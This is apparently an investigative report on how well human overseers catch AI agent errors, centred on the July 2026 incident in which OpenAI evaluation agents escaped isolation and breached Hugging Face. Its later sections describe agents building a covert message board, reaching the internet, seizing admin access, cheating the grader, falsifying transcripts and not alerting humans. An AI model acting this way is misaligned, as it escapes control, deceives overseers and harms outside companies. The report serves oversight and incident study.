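*Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, has the most detailed results. Each of its 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up the charges on a member's account. Each function had to pass automatic checks, which participants ran themselves, before they could hand it over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect, in two others. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the requirements. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

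Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they failed to resolve (79 per cent), they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher when they succeeded than when they failed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). If an overseer tells an investigator "I was sure it was fine", that is probably true, but their confidence is almost no evidence of how well they checked.

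Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and those ratings were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, so a single rating would not help an investigator much.

Resolved tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unresolved ones 5.8. These averages don't show that anyone who spent under six minutes failed to check properly. Repairing a defect also takes time, so some of the gap arose after the participant had noticed it. Tasks that took longer also did not always have higher detection rates. Nine of 12 participants caught the defect in the billing task, which took 6.1 minutes on average, but only one of 12 caught the defect in a timetable task, which took 8.7 minutes.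 In the timetable task, the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", so the program merged back-to-back classes.

Catch rates for the other four defects ranged from 25 to 50 per cent, so the overall figure of 39 per cent depends largely on which six defects the researchers chose.

The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. An investigator looking for comparable people should probably match them on programming skill rather than on how much they use agents.

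The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Across all tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved a defect than when they didn't (147 versus 167). Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the difference went the opposite way. The researchers concluded that gaze was not a reliable marker of whether someone resolved a defect. The measures cover overall eye movement, not time spent looking at the faulty line, so they can't show whether participants looked straight at a defect and missed it, as many radiologists did with nodules.

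When participants resolved the defect, they had spent 62 per cent of the task time not typing, compared with 43 per cent when they did not resolve it. They may have been reading or thinking. It is therefore hard to infer careful checking from a busy activity log, or neglect from a quiet one. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers working with a coding agent, also notes that people may read without interacting.

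### Where the checking broke down

The researchers went through the participants' messages, tests and edits to find where each attempt stopped. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, and testing a cancelled charge would not. To find it, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

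| Where the attempt ended | Tasks | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | Distinguishable or looked at |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Distinguishable or looked at |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | Distinguishable or looked at |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Understood |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | None |
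| Resolved the defect | 28 | None |

The detectability conditions in the right-hand column do not come from the study, and applying them to it takes some judgement. The faulty line was in the editor from the start, so it was presented and within reach. It was hard to distinguish because it looked like ordinary working code. The logs can't show whether someone who missed the fault never looked at the line or looked and couldn't distinguish it, since they may have read the line several times without clicking on anything.

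A wrong test result would have been a much plainer cue than the code, but it did not exist until the participant ran the right test. In most of the unresolved tasks, that cue did not meet the "presented" condition, although the participant could have produced it at any time. An investigator therefore has to say whether the missed cue was the code itself or a test result that the overseer could have generated. The second is harder to prove, because the investigator must show that a competent person would have thought of that particular test.

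Nobody in the experiment faced a deadline, so it did not test whether people notice a defect in time to act on it. Adding the four people who recognised a defect without fixing it to the 28 gives 32 of 71, or 45 per cent, which is the better measure of how many overseers notice.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants resolved then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often. About 92 per cent of attempts in the first round and 91 per cent in the second included something beyond the compulsory checks, so counting an overseer's checks would have missed the improvement.

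A visible failure may also sharpen attention briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should find out what the agent had been doing just before the incident, because an overseer who has just seen several good results is likely to be less suspicious than one who has just fixed a failure.

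### Reading an agent's trace

An overseer can check code by running it, but often has to judge a web-browsing agent's answer from the trace of steps, summaries and screenshots it leaves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The researchers first had people run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising a browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none arrived at the right figure. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington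 State. The interface had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Another participant ordered food through the agent. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a specification, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may account for much of the difference. Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more useful than these percentages. They often said that the process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan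 can still go wrong at one step, and a summary that describes only the plan doesn't show that step.

In the last study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface and compared it with a close copy of the old one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 with the old, a difference too small to mean much. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new. With so few people, the gains in speed and confidence are uncertain.

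The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two sound answers that people had rejected in the old interface.

The new interface showed a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if the agent had not met it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. After an incident, a reviewer should treat a false tick as part of what the overseer saw, and as something that made the fault harder to notice.

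### Approving actions and stepping in

Approval requests need a different test because the overseer has to decide before the action happens. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, from August 2026, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version of the experiment, 34 people saw a plain description of each action and approved or refused it. They blocked 60 per cent of the extra actions and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones, and took about eight seconds over each decision.

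Approval varied a lot with the action. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 let it read private messages, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A person could approve an action without having overlooked anything, since many people would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight. The 40 per cent approval rate therefore mixes people who missed the overreach with people who saw it and did not mind, so an investigator cannot use it as a miss rate.

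Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach requests they saw. They blocked only 40 per cent of the extra actions, although they had fewer requests to deal with and had already said what they cared about. Participants in every version reported a strong sense of control.

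In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight strategies to supervise agents on the live web. The strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people met a problematic action than on whether they could correct it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equal gain in successful interventions. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could tell that a moment called for their judgement. This is close to the condition "distinguishable", which may not be met even when an overseer has a stop button and is watching the right window, because nothing shows them that the next step differs from the last fifty.

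### Code that reviewers think an AI wrote

In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, engineers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not scan it more closely, although many said they reviewed it more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 engineers said they applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, but even they tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention.

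An overseer who says "I always check AI code more carefully" may therefore be spending more time on it without taking more care. The experiment can't provide a catch rate, because the researchers planted faults but did not count how many the participants found. They also told participants that they would not assess anyone's performance.

### How far the rates transfer

Other experiments from 2026 tested people who checked AI output but did not supervise an agent. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written statements about how a piece of code behaves. The programmers accurately judged 74 per cent of the correct statements and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos,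 including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Study | What people checked | Faults caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Code with silent defects | 39% | no figure |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Answers from a browsing agent | 54% | 4% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Every action, one at a time | 60% | 6% |
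| Kaufman and Murali | Statements about code | 49% | 26% |
| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 10% |

Catch rates depend on how hard researchers make the errors to find, so the similar rates here don't mean that people notice about half of all AI errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29 per cent of the smallest planted errors and 55 per cent of the largest. The programmers who judged statements about code rejected so many correct ones (last column) that some of their successes must have been luck or general suspicion.

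Laboratory studies often have the weakness of relying on small samples of students, but the engineers who reviewed labelled code and the people who read agents' traces were working professionals. *Looks Fine to Me* is weaker on this point, because it required only basic Python and all its participants were between 19 and 35. Professionals do not necessarily do better, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

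The frequency of failures is a bigger problem. The coding agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks, and half of the answers in the last trace study were wrong. People who find that many faults have good reason to keep looking. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labellers missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rarer. In one experiment where targets made up 10 per cent of the items, they missed more than half. Radiologists missed cancers more often in ordinary screening, possibly for the same reason. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in several hundred tasks, its overseers will probably catch a smaller share of silent defects than the participants did.

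Participants also had only one task, and they knew researchers were studying them. In interviews before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

Other differences could raise the rate. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said much the same, and how closely they watched also depended on the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. A developer who is about to change a payment system they know well may check more carefully, and know better where to look, than someone paid to spend half an hour on an unfamiliar function.

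Oversight in practice also starts earlier than most of these experiments do. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits for agents in advance, planned work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. An experiment that hands people a finished function measures only the reviewing. An overseer who would have missed the defect in review might have prevented it by planning the task differently, which the catch rate doesn't measure.

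The published rates are probably too high for routine work with a reliable agent. They could be too high or too low for careful work on something important, and nobody has yet measured by how much.

### Using the results as a benchmark

*Looks Fine to Me* contains a figure much closer to *p*, the chance of recognition in the detection formula, than any catch rate in the table. Those rates can't serve as *p* because they include people who never looked at the cue. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and recognised it in 30 of them, or 86 per cent. If the tasks were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 95 per cent. An investigator could start from that range if the overseer had a wrong test result on the screen. The range is probably a little high, since these participants had chosen the test themselves and knew what they were looking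 for.

The results for single defects are a better comparison than the average of 39 per cent if the fault under review resembles one of them. Suppose an overseer approved an agent's code that passed its tests but handled a boundary wrongly. One of 12 people caught a similar mistake in the timetable task, which is good evidence against a finding that any competent person would have seen it. It does not establish that the fault was "not detectable in practice", because with only 12 people the confidence interval reaches 38 per cent. The billing result is also inconclusive. Nine of 12 people caught that defect, which is below the 90 per cent needed for "detectable under normal checking", but the interval extends to 95 per cent.

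The approval experiment can help to judge a request that states its consequences plainly, such as the clearer version, "Delete 40 files, including 1 with no backup", but not "Run cleanup script", which did not mention the invoices. About a third of participants approved a permanent deletion that nobody had asked for, even though the request described it plainly. Some of them presumably thought an old timesheet was not worth keeping, which overseers are less likely to think about customers' invoices. Still, a company that rewrote its requests this way should not expect every overseer to press "Deny".

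## A test case: the warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit flaws in software. It had designed the test environment to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many still found ways to communicate and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had told them to do this; they were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

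According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a warning and failing to act on one are different failures and need different evidence. OpenAI's staff had four known chances to react: a team's observations in late May, an alert on 27 June, an outage and restart in early July, and another alert on 19 July. Somebody noticed a problem each time, but it is less clear how much they saw, whether the information reached the people who could stop the agents, and why those people carried on.

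### What the event table covers

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents that OpenAI released on 26 August: a technical report and a shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report ends with a table of 69 timed events. Only five clearly describe an alert or a responder's action. Nearly all the others record what the agents did, often to the minute. The table omits the late-May observations and the 27 June alert, although the text of the report describes both.

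The table therefore records in detail what the agents did, but includes very little about what anyone at OpenAI had on their screen. Even the entry for the 19 July alert gives only when the monitoring tool triggered it, not when a person opened it or what it contained. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report is almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's account includes code and evidence from its systems.

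The two OpenAI documents also give different dates for the rebuild of the service that the agents had compromised. According to the technical report, the rebuilt version came online on 6 July. The article's timeline puts the rebuild on 8 July, perhaps because it uses the date the repairs ended. Someone who read only the article could think that the agents got back online on the day of the rebuild, but OpenAI had had two days to check its work by then.

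### Late May: a team sees the message board

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note on Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

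OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing else about this observation. It has not named the team or explained how the team members came across the activity, whom they told or what they concluded. They may have opened the message board, or may only have read one agent's transcript. The difference matters because a page of agents answering one another would be much harder to dismiss than a single odd note.

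The programmer Simon Willison can see how OpenAI might have missed a tiny subset of agents leaving each other messages, since a company training a new model presumably gives it thousands of tasks in parallel. This is a good defence of people who never saw the messages, but it doesn't excuse a team that saw them.

OpenAI also judges the early signals differently in its two documents. It writes in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the article that they "should have". Both are claims about detectability, but "should" also implies that somebody fell short of a standard. OpenAI doesn't identify that standard or list which signals it means in either document.

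The breach was more than six weeks away, so there was plenty of time to act. The team may also have had its best chance to change the model itself in late May, because the internal research model that drove most of the attack came out of training runs in May and June. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of those runs. If the team had understood what it was seeing and had been able to stop that training, the model might have turned out differently.

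### 27 June: an alert that staff investigated

On the evening of 26 June (times here are UTC), agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning of its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

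People investigated the alert and correctly identified what the agents were doing, so "failed to notice" is the wrong description of this decision. But they probably missed the new administrator access, because OpenAI first mentions responders finding it on 5 July. The public accounts don't describe what they checked in June, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how hard the access would have been to find.

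Axios reported that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI used the word "advised", which leaves it unclear who made the decision and whether that person knew about the message board.

The advice may have looked reasonable at the time. A hacking test produces activity that resembles hacking, and on-call staff who had investigated many such alerts without finding anything harmful would have had little reason to stop this test. But besides scanning, the responders had found that agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating, so part of the isolation had failed. How alarming that looked depends on how often staff had seen it before, and OpenAI has published no figures for comparable alerts.

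*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) compares OpenAI's decisions to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the shuttle's engineers and managers had come to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging the risks manageable. Something similar could have happened on 27 June if the on-call staff were already familiar with improvised message boards. Several OpenAI researchers later told outside investigators that the models had tended to create them since at least May. But the researchers could have learned this after the breach, so their remarks don't establish what the on-call staff knew in June.

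Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to delay later runs until it understood how the agents were communicating. An investigator could test the on-call advice by giving the same alert and findings, mixed with ordinary ones, to responders elsewhere who do not know the outcome.

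### 4 to 7 July: the outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then blocked the flaw the agents had used, brought a rebuilt service online and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

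The responders detected the takeover, but OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet other responders had found the message board eight days earlier.

"Not apparent" could mean several things. Perhaps nobody gave the leaders the June findings. The findings may have been in a ticket that the leaders could have opened but had no reason to look for. Or the leaders may have read about the message board and taken it for a side effect of the software flaw. The first possibility calls for a rule about handovers, the second for a better way to connect related tickets, and the third for training in what communication between agents can lead to.

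The messages were probably accessible too, because the responders preserved the storage of the service that had held them. OpenAI does not say whether anyone read them before the restart. The rebuild cleared them from the live service.

Singh argues that each team saw only part of the problem, depending on its job. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would register suspicious credentials, and an infrastructure operator would see a service failing. This fits the July response well, since OpenAI found a security flaw and fixed it. The Challenger comparison fits less well, because leaders who did not know about the message board could not have grown used to it.

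The repairs did not keep the agents off the internet for long. The first of the new runs that outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and the agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw by 00:06 on 8 July.

Of the four occasions, the restart is the most directly connected to the breach. If the evaluations had stayed off, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. Restarting was not necessarily careless, since companies routinely bring a service back once they have fixed a known flaw. The decision is much harder to defend if the person who approved it knew that the agents had been working together, but OpenAI has not disclosed who approved it or what they had been told.

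### 19 July: too late for Hugging Face

OpenAI's account contains no alert between the restart and 19 July, a period that includes the whole breach. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, and credited software that looks for unusual behaviour in its infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The agents didn't warn OpenAI either. Outside investigators searched their transcripts and found that between three and six had considered alerting humans, but none of those tried to.

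On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service had come up in its investigation. No public account establishes whether Hugging Face already knew this on 17 July and mentioned it. If it did, OpenAI had a strong cue three days before it made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. The report is compatible with OpenAI's dates but doesn't show what OpenAI's staff had seen.

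The alert on 19 July was about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. It came six days after the last known activity against Hugging Face, too late to prevent that breach. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems, so the alert could have limited the damage there.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool triggers the alert | |
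| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of an underlying server | 3 h 56 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5 h 34 min |

The table shows a long delay, but not how long any person took to respond. The alert went off at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If a responder opened it at once and then investigated for more than five hours, they had many chances to stop the agents. But they may have first seen it only about half an hour before acting. The other alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sunday 5 July, and the outage began on Independence Day. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty.

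### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI now runs AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions and page staff when something looks dangerous. It claims the current system would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

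The claim about detection is plausible. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been online for two days and were writing openly about what they were doing. Three hours after the main message board started, 53 agents had posted on it. If a monitor had only a 10 per cent chance of catching each agent, and those chances were independent, it would have had a 99.6 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chances were not independent, because nearly all the agents used the same model and a monitor that misread one might misread the others, but there was still a great deal of evidence for it to detect.

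But the test favoured the monitor, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the retrospective reviews to catch more of the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. Those changes should make the monitor good at detecting this incident, so its performance here is weak evidence of how it would handle the next one. OpenAI does not say how far the deployed system includes the improvements.

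OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate in either of its August documents. If it ran 20,000 agents in an ordinary week and the monitor wrongly paged staff for one run in every 200, staff would get 100 false pages. If each took half an hour to rule out, they would spend 50 hours on them and might well start to dismiss pages quickly. OpenAI similarly says that auto-review, a tool that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript used in preliminary tests. It does not report how many harmless actions the tool would have flagged.

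Even an accurate page would not have stopped the agents by itself. On 27 June the existing tool produced a real alert, people investigated it, and the run continued. A new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitor. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders had confirmed the activity was real, so this rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. Under the same rule, a page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

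A tool that OpenAI deployed later could probably have detected the breach. The people on duty had no such monitor on these evaluations, so this doesn't show that they could have detected it. OpenAI may deserve criticism for leaving the evaluations unmonitored, but whoever chose where the monitors ran made that decision, not the on-call staff.

For a fairer retrospective test, OpenAI could run the version of the monitor that existed on 7 July on every evaluation from that summer, including the harmless ones, and count how often it would have paged staff. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published since then, describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response, tested on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also covers audits of current internal traffic, which are much better for measuring false alarms than a collection of known incidents.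 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, and *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, also deal with monitoring. Even good figures for the current system would not establish what staff could have seen in June and July.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also interviewed nine researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did and why.

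The investigators did not assess OpenAI's response, which the agreed scope excluded. OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, which rules out the late-May observations and the 19 July alert. The 27 June alert falls within those dates, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

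OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. Singh argues that outside evaluators need a remit that covers the company's decisions. For the four occasions here, such a remit would have been more useful than many more transcripts.

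Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that took the investigators some time to find, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no case where the agents analyzing the transcripts deliberately misled it, but could not rule this out.

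The selection of transcripts also mattered. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. With a larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact actions that had produced them.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions either. The investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent had learned the real time, assuming that the steps between those moments were equally long. If an agent took 60 steps between 10:00 and 11:00, this method would put the end of the thirtieth step at 10:30. But if the tenth step took 40 minutes and the others were equally quick, the thirtieth would really have ended at about 10:50. METR checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate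 in most cases, but settling a dispute over a few minutes would require more precise records.

### Transcripts as evidence

METR also found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because METR found several cases that its automated search had missed. More thorough falsification might leave no sign, but METR would then have expected to see some moderately ambitious attempts, and it found none.

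OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The graders and monitors may use a different record from the one METR received. OpenAI may also count a log as unaffected when it accurately records a false result, much as the light at Three Mile Island correctly showed that a signal had been sent to close the valve. Comparing METR's 96 transcripts with the matching grader and monitor logs would probably show why the two accounts differ.

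The seven per cent figure counts transcripts rather than actions, so most individual entries are probably accurate. But agents have most reason to falsify entries about actions that somebody might hold against them, and an investigation depends on those entries. An important entry therefore needs support from a record that the agent could not alter, such as a network log or the records of the company it attacked.

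OpenAI's copy of the message board may also be compromised, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but could not rule it out.

The agents' reasoning is good evidence of what they were trying to do, and it seems more reliable on this point than their recorded actions. They often wrote quite openly about how they planned to deceive the automated grader, and METR found no evidence that they had manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader. The reasoning is not good evidence of what OpenAI's staff saw.

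### What each decision point supports

None of the four occasions can be labelled "detectable under normal checking" or "not detectable in practice", because OpenAI has not published how its staff handled similar signs on ordinary days. The evidence supports some narrower findings.

| Occasion | Finding | Records that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. Whether it understood the danger is unknown. | What the team had open, its messages at the time, and whom it told |
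| 27 June | Staff noticed and investigated, and advised against stopping the run. Whether that was reasonable is unknown. | The alert and ticket as they appeared, the rules for stopping a run, and the outcomes of similar alerts |
| 4 to 7 July | Responders found the takeover. Their leaders apparently lacked, or did not grasp, what other staff had learned in June. | Handover notes, who opened the June ticket, and the approval to restart with its reasons |
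| 19 July | The alert came too late to protect Hugging Face, but possibly in time to limit the damage to OpenAI. | When the alert reached a person, when they opened it, and who was on duty |

Many of these records probably still exist, since companies usually keep tickets, pages and chat messages. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the incident. Axios reports that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.
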